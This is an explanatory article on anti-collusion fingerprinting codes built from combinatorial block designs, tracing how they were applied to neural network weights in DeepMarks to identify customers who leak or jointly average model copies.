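# Anti-collusion fingerprinting codes from block designs, and their use in tracing leaked neural networks

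## The problem: tracing a leak when customers combine their copies

Anti-collusion fingerprinting codes help the seller of a digital product identify which customers leaked it, even if several of them combined their copies to hide their involvement. The seller hides a different mark, called a fingerprint, in each copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the customer who received it. In the early 2000s, a group at the University of Maryland used block designs, which are tables from combinatorics, to build one family of these codes for images and other media. *DeepMarks* (Chen, Rohani and Koushanfar, 2018) applied the codes to the weights of neural networks, the numbers that a network learns in training.

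Weights do leak. On or about 28 January 2024 a user with the handle "Miqu Dev" uploaded a large language model under the name miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, give the case as their example of a private model escaping its developer. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed on X that the model was Mistral's. In the post, which Dataconomy (2024) reproduced, he put the leak down to "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and called the file a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. (To quantise a model is to round its weights to shorter numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and a mark in the weights has to survive the rounding.)

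According to Mistral, a customer's employee leaked the copy, and the copy carried a mark. It is unclear whether the mark differed from customer to customer. VentureBeat's longer excerpt from the post doesn't address this, though Mensch did mention "a few selected customers". If all of those customers had the same mark, it would have identified the model as Mistral's but not who leaked it, and Mistral may have found the employee some other way.

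Liu, Trappe and colleagues (2005), in *Multimedia Fingerprinting Forensics for Traitor Tracing*, distinguish ownership watermarks from fingerprints. An ownership watermark only has to support a yes-or-no claim, so it can be the same in every copy and carry very little information. A fingerprint has to identify one customer among perhaps thousands. It also has to survive customers averaging their copies, which weakens marks that differ between copies but leaves an identical ownership mark unchanged. The term has since broadened, and Xu and colleagues use "model fingerprint" for any signature that identifies a model, including an ownership mark. Only a fingerprint in the older sense, with a different mark for each customer, helps trace a leak.

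To read a mark in the weights, the seller also needs the weights. Chen and colleagues call this the white-box setting. Mistral had the weights in the miqu case because anyone could download the files. If the leaker had kept them on a private server and sold access to the model's answers, Mistral could not have read a mark in the weights.

### Adding a mark and reading it back

The schemes in question treat the product as a long list of N numbers, the host x. For an image these might be brightness values or frequency coefficients, and for a network they are weights. For customer j the seller makes a second list of the same length, the fingerprint fⱼ, with much smaller entries, and adds the two:

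yⱼ = x + fⱼ

This is called additive embedding. For images, the seller scales each entry of the fingerprint to be too small for the eye to notice. A leaked copy usually has further distortion z from compression or deliberate tampering. If the seller kept the original, they can subtract x, which leaves fⱼ + z. Otherwise they have to treat the whole host as noise, which makes the fingerprint much harder to read.

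The seller builds every fingerprint from the same v basis signals, vectors u₁ to u_v that look like random noise. They are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and the inner product of any two (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is zero. In practice, a random number generator produces vectors that come close enough. To read a mark, the seller takes its inner product with each basis signal, which gives a correlation score for that signal. Because the signals are orthogonal, the score for u₃ depends only on how much of u₃ is in the mark. Independent noise in the copy adds an error to each score, but the typical error is no larger than the noise in a single entry, however many entries there are. The seller can therefore read a mark that is very faint at every entry, provided there are enough entries.

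The simplest scheme gives each customer a separate basis signal. Customer j's fingerprint is √E · uⱼ, where E is the fingerprint's energy (its squared length). If customer j leaks the copy unaltered, the score for uⱼ is near √E and all the others are near zero, and the seller names the customer whose score exceeds a threshold. The scheme separates customers as widely as possible, but it needs n signals for n customers, and n cannot exceed N.

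The plain version of the detector also has to compute n scores. In *Joint Coding and Embedding for Collusion-Resistant Fingerprinting*, Trappe, Wu and Liu reduce this work with a search that first correlates the mark with the sum of a whole group of signals, then splits the group only if the result is high enough. In a test on one image, Liu and colleagues used 14 correlations to find a single leaker among 128 customers. The search needs a fairly clean copy, because each sum adds noise from all the signals in the group.

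### What averaging does to one signal per customer

Suppose K customers average their copies number by number. Each yⱼ contains the same host x, so the result is x plus the average of the K fingerprints. The averaged copy is closer to the unmarked original than any of the copies that went into it, so the colluders lose no quality. Each fingerprint shrinks to 1/K of its strength. The colluders could use unequal shares, but anyone who contributed more than 1/K would keep a higher score than the others and run a greater risk of being caught. Trappe and colleagues treat equal shares as the fairest arrangement when all the colluders want to stay hidden.

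The geometry is short enough to do by hand. The averaged mark consists of K orthogonal pieces, each of length √E/K, so its squared length is K · E/K² = E/K, and it lies √(E/K) from zero. Its squared distance from an innocent customer's mark is E + E/K, because the two are orthogonal. For a colluder's mark, one piece partly cancels, and the squared distance is E(1 − 1/K)² + (K − 1)E/K², which simplifies to E(K − 1)/K. So the averaged mark lies

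- √(E(K − 1)/K) from the mark of each colluder,
- √(E(K + 1)/K) from the mark of everyone else.

With E = 1 the figures run as follows.

| Colluders K | Distance to a colluder's mark | Distance to an innocent's mark | Distance to zero | Each colluder's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

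With ten colluders, the guilty marks lie at a distance of 0.95 from the combined copy's mark and the innocent ones at 1.05, and each colluder's score is a tenth of what a lone leaker would score. Without noise, a score of 0.1 would still identify a colluder, because innocent customers would score zero. Noise can make a score that small hard to detect.

Liu and colleagues calculated how much damage collusion does for a host of 10,000 numbers, 10,000 customers, and noise with as much energy as the fingerprint. They required at least an 80% chance of catching one or more colluders, and at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false accusation. In units of the noise, a lone leaker scores about 100. The threshold has to be a little above 5, because with so many innocent customers, noise is likely to give some of them high scores. Twenty-eight colluders score about 3.6 each on average, so the seller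 catches someone only because noise usually pushes at least one of them over the threshold. With more than 28 colluders, the scheme no longer meets both requirements. With 50 copies and a detector that accuses only the top scorer, the chance of tracing anybody is 4%.

Twenty-eight colluders out of ten thousand customers is a small group, but that figure applies to a well-behaved additive scheme whose seller has kept the original. Other kinds of embedding can fail with far fewer colluders. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026) examined five neural audio watermarking systems and found that averaging only two personalized copies severely degraded tracing.

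### A ceiling for every scheme

Ergun, Kilian and Kumar (1999), in *A Note on the Limits of Collusion-Resistant Watermarks*, proved that no choice of fingerprints can remove the limit. They were the first to show that on the order of √(N/ln N) colluders can defeat the marks, where N is the number of entries that carry them. If the number of basis signals, v, equals N, the formula becomes √(v/ln v). The bound does not depend on the number of customers.

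The attack averages the colluders' copies and adds a little random noise, so the colluders need to know almost nothing about the scheme. Suppose customers 1 to K blend their copies this way, and the seller's detector accuses customer 1 more often than any other. If customer K + 1 takes customer 1's place, the new blend differs from the old one by at most 1/K of the largest distance between two marked copies. Once K is large enough, the added noise hides most of that difference, so the detector still accuses customer 1 some of the time, even though customer 1's copy wasn't used. A seller who wants a reasonable chance of catching a colluder must therefore accept a rate of false accusations that, for a given number of colluders, falls no faster than a fixed power of 1/N. The exponent gets smaller as the number of colluders grows.

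The theorem covers any scheme in which a document is a list of real numbers and ordinary Euclidean distance measures the damage to it. Kilian, Shamoon and colleagues had already shown, in *Resistance of Digital Watermarks to Collusive Attacks* (1998), that if the marks follow a normal distribution, erasing them takes at least on the order of √(N/ln m) copies, where m is the number of copies in circulation. Unless m is extremely large, this lower bound matches the theorem's upper bound up to a constant factor, so simple random marks are about as good as marks can be at surviving large coalitions. For N = 10,000, √(N/ln N) is about 33, which is close to the 28 of Liu and colleagues, but this is partly luck because neither theorem fixes the constant.

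A better code therefore has to use fewer signals or identify small groups of colluders exactly.

### Building every fingerprint from the same signals

Code modulation is the step that makes such codes possible. Instead of giving each customer one signal, the seller gives each customer a codeword, a string of v zeros and ones, and builds the fingerprint from all v basis signals at once:

fⱼ = √(E/v) · (b₁ⱼu₁ + b₂ⱼu₂ + … + b_vⱼu_v)

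Each sign bᵢⱼ is +1 where the codeword has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0. The factor in front keeps the total energy at E. The seller recovers the codeword by computing the v correlation scores and comparing each with a threshold. Since v signals allow 2^v patterns of signs, the number of customers can now be far larger than the number of signals.

Averaging works differently on such marks. Trappe and colleagues give the example of two colluders with the codewords 1110 and 1101. Their signs, (+1, +1, +1, −1) and (+1, +1, −1, +1), average to (+1, +1, 0, 0). The score keeps its full strength where the two agree and is zero where they disagree. A threshold between 0 and 1 turns this into 1100, which has a 1 exactly where both colluders had one. With three colluders, the possible averages are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. In general, the hardest averages to tell apart are 1, where all K colluders have +1,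 and (K − 2)/K, where one of them has −1.

A seller could also leave out the signal wherever the codeword has a 0 and put the saved energy into the 1s. Trappe and colleagues compared this with using plus and minus signs and found that it gives a wider gap between a 0 and a 1 only when fewer than a quarter of the digits are 1s. Their own codewords are usually mostly 1s, so plus and minus signs are normally the better choice.

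Using fewer signals makes the colluders harder to identify. Chen and colleagues credit the overlap between coded fingerprints with softening the effect of collusion, and this is clearly right for the digits on which all the colluders agree. But to identify the colluders, the seller must also detect when one colluder's digit differs from the others', and each digit carries only 1/v of the fingerprint's energy. The gap the seller must detect is 2√(E/v)/K, compared with √E/K when each customer has a separate signal. With 16 signals, the gap is half as large for the same energy and number of colluders.

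The choice of codewords matters just as much. If a third customer held the codeword 1100, the blend of 1110 and 1101 would incriminate that innocent customer. The Maryland group used block designs to choose codewords that prevent this for colluding groups up to a fixed size. The number of signals needed grows only as the square root of the number of customers. Trappe, Wu and Liu presented the method in three conference papers in 2002, including *Joint Coding and Embedding* and *Collusion-resistant fingerprinting for multimedia*. Z. Jane Wang joined them for the full journal version, *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia*, published in April 2003.

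## Choosing a code that names the colluders

When colluders average their copies, the seller reads a string that has a 1 only where every colluder's codeword has a 1. This string is called the AND of their codewords. To identify the colluders from it, the seller needs a code in which different groups always give different strings. An anti-collusion code has this property for all groups of K or fewer customers, and K is called its resilience.

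The simplest such code, which Liu and colleagues call trivial, gives each customer a codeword with a single 0, in a different position for each customer. For four customers, the codewords are 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. The positions of the 0s in the AND of the colluders' codewords identify all the colluders, however many there are. But the code needs as many signals as there are customers, which is no fewer than giving each customer a separate signal. Block designs can serve more customers with the same number of signals, but they only identify all the colluders if the group is no larger than a set limit.

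### Block designs

A (v, k, λ) block design is a set of v points and a list of k-point subsets, called blocks, such that every pair of points appears in exactly λ blocks. A small example has the points 1 to 7 and the blocks 124, 136, 157, 235, 267, 347 and 456. Each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly one block (points 2 and 6, for example, appear together only in 267), so this is a (7,3,1) design.

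The three parameters fix the number of blocks. Any one point forms a pair with each of the v − 1 others, and each of those pairs occurs λ times. A block that contains the point accounts for k − 1 of these occurrences, so every point lies in r = λ(v − 1)/(k − 1) blocks. All v points together therefore fill vr places in the list. The n blocks have nk places, and setting the two equal gives

n = λv(v − 1)/(k(k − 1)).

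Both r and n must be whole numbers, which rules out many combinations. A combination can pass this test and still have no design, as is the case for (43,7,1). According to Liu and colleagues, finding a general method for deciding which designs exist is an unsolved problem.

The incidence matrix of a design has a row for each point and a column for each block, with a 1 where the point lies in the block. To make a code, the seller swaps the 0s and 1s and gives each customer one column as a codeword. Each point now stands for a basis signal, and each customer's codeword has 0s at the k points of their block. For the (7,3,1) design the code is:

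| Signal | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 | Customer 4 | Customer 5 | Customer 6 | Customer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Why up to k − 1 colluders can be named

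The AND of the colluders' codewords is 0 exactly at the points that lie in at least one colluder's block. The seller has to work out which blocks make up this union.

If λ = 1, each pair of points lies in exactly one block, so two different blocks share at most one point. Suppose at most k − 1 customers colluded. An innocent customer's block has k points, and each colluder's block contains at most one of them, so at least one point lies outside the union of the colluders' blocks. Only the colluders' own blocks lie wholly inside the union, so it identifies the group, and the code has resilience K = k − 1.

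The same argument gives the seller a quick way to find the colluders, called the striking-out procedure. The seller begins by suspecting everyone. At each signal that reads 1, the seller clears every customer whose codeword has a 0 there. This never clears a colluder, because a signal reads 1 only when all the colluders have a 1 there. It clears every innocent customer, because their block has a point outside the union of the colluders' blocks, where the signal reads 1 and their codeword has a 0.

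Suppose customers 6 and 7 average their copies. Their codewords are 1100110 and 1110001, and the signs average to (+1, +1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0), which the seller reads as 1100000. Signal 1 rules out customers 1, 2 and 3, and signal 2 rules out customers 4 and 5, leaving only the two colluders.

Liu and colleagues tried a larger code, from a (16,4,1) design, on a standard test photograph. They averaged the copies of customers 1, 4 and 8 and compressed the result as a JPEG at 50% quality. The digits they read back were exactly the AND of the three codewords, with six of the sixteen digits still 1. The procedure depends on reading the digits correctly, because misreading a 0 as a 1 can clear a colluder and misreading a 1 as a 0 can leave an innocent customer under suspicion.

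The claim in Trappe and colleagues' 2002 paper that resilience is k − 1 for every value of λ is false. Replacing each block of the (7,3,1) design with the four points it leaves out gives a (7,4,2) design, which should have resilience 3 according to the claim. Its first three codewords are 1101000, 1010010 and 1000101, and the AND of any two of them is 1000000. The seller therefore can't tell which two of the three customers colluded, so the code fails even with groups of two.

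Liu and colleagues state and prove the theorem only for λ = 1, although they discuss general λ in the paragraphs before it. *New Digital Fingerprint Code Construction Scheme Using Group-Divisible Design* (Kang, Sinha and Lee, 2006) also gives the theorem with λ = 1, in a summary of results from the 2003 journal paper. A seller who picks a design from a published table should check that λ is 1.

### How many customers a design can serve

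With λ = 1 and k = K + 1, the number of customers is n = v(v − 1)/(K(K + 1)). Four small designs give:

| Design | Signals v | Block size k | Customers n | Resilience K | Customers per signal n/v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7,3,1) | 7 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| (13,4,1) | 13 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| (16,4,1) | 16 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 1.25 |
| (31,6,1) | 31 | 6 | 31 | 5 | 1 |

Only the (16,4,1) design serves more customers than it has signals. The other three are worse than the trivial code, which serves as many customers with the same number of signals and can identify a colluding group of any size.

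These three designs are as small as their resilience allows. Fisher's inequality says that a block design has at least as many blocks as points, n ≥ v. To prove it, multiply the incidence matrix by its transpose. The product has r at each place on the diagonal and λ everywhere else. Since r is larger than λ, this v × v matrix is invertible, so the incidence matrix has rank v and must have at least v columns. Putting the formula for n into n ≥ v gives

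K² + K + 1 ≤ v.

The designs with 7, 13 and 31 points meet this bound exactly. The inequality also guarantees that at least one digit is still 1 after K customers collude, because K blocks cover at most K(K + 1) points. Trappe and colleagues made this a separate condition in their 2002 definition.

With v = 10,000 signals, the bound allows a resilience of up to 99. That is about three times √(v/ln v), and a number of colluders on that order can defeat any scheme by averaging their copies and adding a little noise. The two results are compatible because the resilience proof assumes the seller reads every digit correctly.

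The seller can serve many more customers than there are signals only if v is well above K² + K + 1. Serving n customers takes about √(nK(K + 1)) signals, so for a fixed K, doubling the signals roughly quadruples the customers. With K = 10, a million customers would need about 10,500 signals, if such a design exists. The smallest v that is large enough and makes r and n whole numbers is 10,561.

Liu and colleagues list constructions for several infinite families of designs, including affine geometries. For a prime p, the points of an affine geometry are all lists of d numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the blocks are the straight lines, with arithmetic done modulo p. Any two points lie on exactly one line and each line has p points, so the geometry is a (p^d, p, 1) design. With p = 11 and d = 4, the code uses 14,641 signals for 1,948,584 customers and has resilience 10.

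For the same energy and number of colluders, the gap that the seller must detect is about 60 times smaller with so many signals than with a separate signal for each customer. A code that needs fewer signals is therefore easier to read and store.

### Group testing, and a code that leaves too many suspects

Cheng and Miao (2011), in *On Anti-Collusion Codes and Detection Algorithms for Multimedia Fingerprinting*, showed that the seller's problem is equivalent to one in group testing, where a laboratory looks for a few infected people among many by testing mixtures of their blood samples. Each sample goes into several mixtures, and a mixture tests positive if it contains at least one infected sample. Customers correspond to samples, colluders to infected samples, signals to mixtures, and signals that read 0 to positive tests. An anti-collusion code is a plan for mixing the samples so that every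 group of up to K infected people gives a different set of positive tests. Cheng and Miao point out that almost all the anti-collusion codes known at the time were already in the group-testing literature under another name.

Cheng and Miao also found a problem with the striking-out procedure. They gave an example with seven customers whose codewords are

0010111, 1001011, 1100101, 1110010, 0111001, 1011100, 0101100.

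Every group of one or two customers has a different AND, so the code has resilience 2. When customers 1 and 7 collude, the seller reads 0000100. No other group of one or two gives this string, but striking out clears only customers 2, 4 and 5, so innocent customers 3 and 6 remain under suspicion.

The seller could still find the right pair by comparing the string with the AND of every possible group. This is easy with seven customers, but the number of groups grows roughly as the Kth power of the number of customers, so the search is infeasible for a million customers and K = 10. Striking out takes at most one comparison for each signal of each customer.

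Striking out works only if no K blocks together cover another customer's block, which is a stronger requirement than distinct ANDs. Block designs with λ = 1 meet it, as the resilience proof showed. The code above does not, because customer 7's block has four points and, together with customer 1's, covers the blocks of customers 3 and 6. Changing customer 7's codeword to 0101110 turns the code into a (7,3,1) design and removes the problem. Cheng and Miao note that any code with resilience K allows striking out for groups of up to K − 1.

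Codes with the stronger property are also called superimposed codes, and they have uses outside fingerprinting. *Ultra-Resilient Superimposed Codes* (De Marco and Kowalski, 2025) develops versions for distributed computing and communication, where the codewords may not be aligned with one another.

### Later codes that need fewer signals

The resilience proof requires only that no pair of points lies in more than one block. Kang and colleagues therefore used group-divisible designs, in which some pairs appear in no block. For a prime s, their construction uses sᵖ signals to serve s²ᵖ⁻² customers with resilience K = s − 1, where p is a whole number that sets the size of the code. With s = 3 and p = 5, for example, 243 signals serve 6,561 customers at K = 2.

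The affine recipe with p = 3 and d = 5 gives a block design that also has 243 signals and serves 9,801 customers. The paper argued that block designs of this size were missing from the standard tables or unavailable, but only the first is true, since the tables stopped at 1,641 blocks. The group-divisible code is a convenient alternative, but it serves fewer customers.

Larger savings come from building a code in two layers. *Anti-Collusion Digital Fingerprinting Codes via Partially Cover-Free Families* (Bose and Mukerjee, 2010) describes a method that Li and colleagues published in 2009. In one instance, each customer gets a different polynomial of degree at most three over a number system with 32 elements. There are 32⁴, or 1,048,576, such polynomials. The seller evaluates each one at 31 places and sets aside 32 signals for each place, one for every possible value. The customer's codeword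 has a 0 at the signal matching their polynomial's value at each place, and 1s everywhere else.

Two different cubics agree in at most three places. Ten colluders can therefore match an innocent customer in at most 30 of the 31 places, which leaves at least one place to clear that customer. This code serves over a million customers with resilience 10 using only 992 signals, where a block design would need more than 10,000. A weakness of block designs is that the number of signals grows with the square root of the number of customers, which other anti-collusion codes can avoid.

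Bose and Mukerjee shortened such codes further by using a more compact code in the inner layer. For K = 2, one of their examples serves 6,972 customers with 60 signals, while a block design with 60 signals could serve at most 590. However, striking out is guaranteed to work only if the seller leaves out 83 of the codewords. With all 6,972 codewords, every group of one or two still has a different AND, but the seller may have to search through the pairs to find the right one.

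Cheng and Miao shortened the code in another way, by using the signals where every colluder has a 0. Code modulation uses plus and minus signs, so these signals average to −1, and a second threshold can separate them from those where the colluders' bits differ. The seller can then clear every customer who has a 1 in any of these signals. For example, four customers can share three signals with the codewords 110, 101, 011 and 000, and the seller can identify any pair of colluders. If customers 1 and 4 collude, the average is (0, 0, −1), and the seller can clear customers 2 and 3 because they have a 1 in the third signal. The AND alone would not identify the pair, because it is 000 for customers 2 and 4 as well.

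Cheng and Miao nested such codes to obtain a formula that gives 64 customers for 15 signals and about 1.07 billion for 135 signals, all with resilience 2. The seller has to recognise both extremes of the average, +1 and −1, but the gaps are the same size at both ends.

| Code | Resilience K | Signals | Customers | Does striking out work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block design (207,3,1) | 2 | 207 | 7,107 | Yes |
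| Group-divisible design | 2 | 243 | 6,561 | Yes |
| Two-layer code with compact inner layer | 2 | 60 | 6,972 | For 6,889 of the customers |
| Nested code read at both extremes | 2 | 135 | 1,073,741,824 | Yes, with two thresholds |
| Affine block design | 10 | 14,641 | 1,948,584 | Yes |
| Two-layer code from cubics | 10 | 992 | 1,048,576 | Yes |

### Probabilistic codes for stronger attackers

All these codes assume that colluders average their copies and cannot change individual digits. If they could, customers 6 and 7 in the (7,3,1) example might set every digit where their codes differ to 1. The seller would read 1110111, and striking out would clear every customer, including those two.

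In 1995, Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed a code for tracing colluders. They assumed that colluders can find the digits where their copies differ and set them as they like, but cannot change a digit on which all their copies agree. This "marking assumption" suits software or compressed files, where each digit is stored in its own place. Liu and colleagues argue that it overstates what colluders can do to images, because each basis signal is spread across the whole image and overlaps with the others.

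In the Boneh–Shaw code for four customers, A, B, C and D start with the codewords 111, 011, 001 and 000. The seller repeats each digit many times and shuffles the copies into a secret order. If B is innocent, the colluders can't tell copies of the first digit from copies of the second, because A, C and D each have the same digit in both positions. Whatever they do, the share of 1s should be about the same in both sets of copies, so a large difference is evidence against B. To serve many customers, Boneh and Shaw combined this code with an outer layer of random codewords.

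The seller can make the chance of a false accusation as small as they like by adding repetitions, but this makes the code very long. For 1,024 customers, Liu and colleagues give its length as around a million digits, compared with around a hundred for their own code. This comparison makes the block design look better than it is, because Boneh and Shaw were protecting against much more capable attackers. However, Boneh and Shaw's code is only guaranteed to identify one member of the group, while an anti-collusion code identifies them all.

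In 2003 Gábor Tardos found a much shorter code for the same kind of attacker. For each digit, the seller picks a secret probability and gives each customer a 1 with that probability. When a copy leaks, the seller scores every customer by how well their codeword matches it, giving more weight to matches that are unlikely by chance. The seller then accuses anyone whose score is above a threshold. The code needs about 100·K²·ln(1/ε) digits, where ε is the chance of accusing a given innocent customer. Under the marking assumption, no code can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

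For a million customers, ten colluders and at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of accusing any innocent person, Tardos's formula gives a code length of about 210,000 digits. Later work has reduced the constant in the formula considerably, but even the original code's error bound holds for every strategy that the marking assumption allows, which is an advantage over the 992-signal code from cubics. The anti-collusion codes make no errors if the seller reads every digit correctly, but their resilience K does not measure how likely a correct reading is.

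## Marking a network's weights and reading a leaked copy: DeepMarks

Adding a fingerprint directly works for images, but small changes to a network's weights can make its answers worse, and it is hard to predict by how much. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) changed an image classifier's weights directly to give it a 256-digit ownership mark. At the mildest setting that made every digit readable, the error rate rose from 8.04% to 10.57%. When they instead trained the network to classify images and carry the mark at the same time, the error rate was 7.97%.

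Uchida and colleagues mentioned that an owner could use their method to give each recipient a different mark, but they didn't deal with collusion. Chen and colleagues dealt with it in DeepMarks, which they published in 2018 and revised for a conference in 2019. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) describes DeepMarks as Uchida's algorithm combined with an anti-collusion code.

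### Embedding and reading a fingerprint

DeepMarks usually puts the mark in one convolutional layer, which has a set of filters, small blocks of weights that the network slides across an image. The seller averages the filters position by position and writes the result as a list w of N numbers. For 3×3 filters applied to the three channels of a colour image, N is 27. The seller uses the average because it stays the same if a leaker reorders the filters, which the leaker could do without changing the network's answers by adjusting the next layer to match.

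The seller also draws a secret matrix X of random numbers, with v rows and N columns. The product Xw is a list of v numbers, each of which is a random weighted sum of all the averaged weights. The aim is to make this list equal to customer j's fingerprint fⱼ. Chen and colleagues build fⱼ by code modulation but leave out the scaling factor, so each correlation score should be +1 or −1. (Their 2018 formula has uⱼ where it should have uᵢ, which they corrected in 2019.)

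The seller then takes the trained network and fine-tunes a separate copy for each customer, which means training it a little further, with the loss

L = L₀ + γ · MSE(fⱼ − Xw).

Here L₀ is the ordinary training loss, MSE is the mean squared difference between the fingerprint and Xw, and γ sets how much the fingerprint term counts. Training adjusts the weights to make L small, which favors weights that do the original task well and carry the fingerprint.

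The change can be very small. With 576 averaged weights and 31 signals, about 0.01 per averaged weight is enough if the scores start near zero. The seller doesn't need the original network to read the mark, because fine-tuning makes the whole of Xw, including the original weights' contribution, match the fingerprint.

To read a leaked copy, the seller averages the filters of the marked layer, multiplies the result by X, and computes the correlation scores. A score above 0.85 counts as a 1 and anything else as a 0. The seller then looks for the customer or group whose codewords would produce the resulting string.

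### Why averaging the models averages the fingerprints

A network's answers depend on its weights in a complicated way, but the mark doesn't. Averaging filters, multiplying by X and taking inner products are all linear operations. If K customers average their weights, then

X · (w₁ + … + w_K)/K = (f₁ + … + f_K)/K.

The seller therefore reads the average of the fingerprints, just as with an image. Chen and colleagues also use the example of customers 6 and 7 colluding under the (7,3,1) code, but both versions of DeepMarks misprint customer 4's second digit as 1 instead of 0. With that error, striking out would leave customer 4, who is innocent, under suspicion in this example.

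This simple relationship no longer holds when a seller has to read a mark from the model's answers. For that setting, *BlackCATT* (2026) describes a method that trains the marks against simulated averages of the customers' models.

The size of each score matters as well as its sign. If one colluder had a score of +3 and another had −1, their average would be +1, and the seller would wrongly conclude that both had a 1. The mean squared error helps prevent this because it pulls every score towards +1 or −1. Uchida and colleagues only needed each score to fall on the correct side of zero, so they used a loss that doesn't fix its size.

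With exact scores, a threshold of 0.85 works for any group of up to 13 colluders, so the seller doesn't need to know how many there were. The score is 1 when all of them have a 1 in a given position, and 11/13, or about 0.846, when one of 13 has a 0. But a score that should be 1 will be misread if it drops by just 0.15.

In 2019, Chen and colleagues stopped embedding once a customer's codeword read correctly. This does not guarantee that the fingerprint will survive collusion. A 0 reads correctly at any score up to 0.85, but if five customers collude and four of them have scores of 1 for a digit, the fifth customer's score must be no higher than 0.25 for the average to read as a 0. A seller should therefore check the scores as well as the codeword before releasing a copy.

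### Does the layer have enough free numbers?

The layer needs at least as many averaged weights as there are signals to produce any chosen fingerprint exactly, because Xw = fⱼ is a set of v equations in N unknowns. Uchida and colleagues likewise concluded that a mark should have fewer digits than there are averaged weights. However, Li and colleagues list a result for the same method in which 1,024 digits were read without error from 576 averaged weights. Uchida's method can exceed the limit because it only has to get the signs right. For random sums, the limit for matching signs is about twice the number of weights, which fits this result. DeepMarks also needs accurate scores, so the stricter limit applies.

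In their 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues say that they put the fingerprints in the first convolutional layer. They tested two image classifiers, one for MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and one for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). With 3×3 filters, the first layer has only 9 averaged weights for a greyscale image and 27 for a colour image, fewer than the 31 their main code needs.

With too few weights, training can only find the closest fit to the intended scores, which on average reproduces a fraction N/v of each one. A score that should be 1 would average 0.29 on MNIST, far below the threshold. On CIFAR-10 it would average 0.87, but the scores would vary so much that nearly half of the 1s would be misread. The perfect readings Chen and colleagues report are therefore very unlikely to have come from the layer and averaging they describe. They may have used a later layer or averaged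 over a different dimension.

The 2019 paper no longer names the first layer. For a comparison on CIFAR-10, the group used the same layer as Uchida and colleagues, whose main tests used one with 576 averaged weights. That is more than enough for 31 signals, and with resilience 5 it could serve up to 11,040 customers. Every later convolutional layer in the MNIST network also has at least 288 averaged weights. Anyone repeating the work could still choose an unsuitable layer. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested their own version of DeepMarks on CIFAR-10 using a layer with 432 weights. That number matches sixteen 3×3 filters on a colour image, which would again leave 27 weights after averaging.

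### Accuracy and tracing in the original tests

In 2018, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the networks for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, with γ = 0.1. They also tried 5 epochs on MNIST and found that colluder detection was just as good. The 2019 paper uses 5 epochs throughout and gives the same accuracies:

| Network | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without a fingerprint | Fine-tuned with a fingerprint |
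|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52% | 99.66% | 99.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.85% | 91.99% | 92.03% |

Fingerprinting did not visibly reduce test accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may even help by reducing overfitting, but the evidence for a benefit is weak. Most of the improvement also appears without a fingerprint, and the rest amounts to six test images out of 10,000 on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10.

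DeepMarks tested collusion with the (31,6,1) code by drawing 10,000 random groups of customers for each group size. On both networks, it identified every colluder and accused no one else when the group had five or fewer members. With the (13,4,1) code, the same was true for up to three colluders. Both limits match the theoretical ones.

The simulations provide less evidence than their number suggests, because 31 customers form only 465 pairs and 10,000 draws repeat each pair about 21 times. Once all 31 copies have accurate scores, the result for every group of up to five follows from linearity and the resilience proof. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can make the scores as accurate as the resilience proof requires. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of draws to 1,000 in 2019, which hardly weakens the evidence.

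The colluders also need a working model. In 2019, Chen and colleagues averaged the marked layer from three customers' copies and put the result into customer 1's network, leaving its other layers unchanged. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.14%, so this form of collusion did not reduce accuracy. They give no accuracy for a network with all its layers averaged, though customers who don't know where the mark is would be more likely to produce one.

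In the same test, DeepMarks identified all three colluders, while separate marks made with Uchida's method had a detection rate of 3.84%. Uchida's method was a weak baseline because it has no procedure for finding colluders, so Chen and colleagues had to choose at random among the groups that could have produced the averaged mark.

A more useful comparison is with giving each customer a separate signal, which Chen and colleagues tested in 2018 with 30 customers on MNIST. When customers 5, 10 and 15 colluded, a threshold of 0.3 identified all three. When seven customers colluded, no threshold separated them from the innocent customers, and Chen and colleagues drew one that wrongly flagged customer 30.

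This test doesn't show that the block design is better, because the coded fingerprints had far more energy. Each one combined 31 signals at full strength, while each of the others used only one. In the one-signal test, each of the seven colluders should score about 0.14. With the same energy as a coded fingerprint, they would score about 0.8, well above the errors that made customer 30 look guilty. Seven colluders are also more than the (31,6,1) code can reliably identify.

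### Fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting

A customer may fine-tune a copy for their own use, or a leaker may do so to damage the mark. In 2018, Chen and colleagues retrained the marked networks with the ordinary loss alone and could still identify every group of up to five colluders. In 2019, they defined this attack as retraining on the customer's own new data, but only simulated it by adding random noise to the weights. The noise lowered the network's accuracy before it damaged the mark.

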